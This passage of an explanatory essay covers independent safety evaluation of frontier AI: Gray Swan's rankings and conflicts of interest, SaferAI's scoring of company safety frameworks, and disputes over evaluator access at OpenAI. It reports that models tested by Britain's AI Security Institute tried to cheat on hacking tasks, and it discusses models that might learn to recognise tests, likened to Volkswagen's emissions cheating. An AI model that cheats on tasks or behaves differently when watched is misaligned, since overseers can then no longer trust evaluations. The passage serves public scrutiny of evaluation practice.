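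Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and an OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's ranking. Those ties don't make the result wrong, and Anthropic's models also did well. Gray Swan publishes its data but keeps the test questions private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work. A second tester with no customers among the labs would be the best check. The British government's AI Security Institute has run its own tests, and all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to cheat on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Its tasks were different, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Gray Swan's ranking.

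Private questions make it harder for a lab to train its model on the answers, but a lab can still train on similar scenarios. This is fine if the model learns not to cheat in general, but it's a problem if the model learns what a test looks like, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only then. Testers can guard against this by replacing scenarios often and comparing the scores with how agents behave in ordinary use.

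Rating companies is harder than rating models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The ratings help identify gaps, such as missing limits on how much risk a company will accept. But they measure what companies have written, so a lab could raise its score by improving the document without changing its behavior.

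Few consumers will see any of this, because app stores don't display it. American law requires carmakers to show government crash ratings on the window stickers of new cars. Similar ratings for AI would have to keep up with new releases. As of early December, Gray Swan's four newest reports covered models released within a single week. The ratings would also have to cover the consumer app, not just the model behind it.

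### Letting evaluators inside

Some of what the public tests miss can be seen only from inside a lab. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangement looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the program and praised the choice of partners, but agreed that the program fell short of the pledge.

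By early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the four, had complained that OpenAI limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Publishing the agreement would let others judge who is right. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether the approach in Anthropic's pledge will create meaningful oversight.

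Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. He found that the employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will mean no invitation next time. He calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured," but gaps in the rules can't establish that, and Apollo's public complaint is a small piece of evidence against it. Still, a lab that chooses its own evaluators and decides what they may see keeps a good deal of control over the result. A regulator could reduce that control by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fee charged to every lab.
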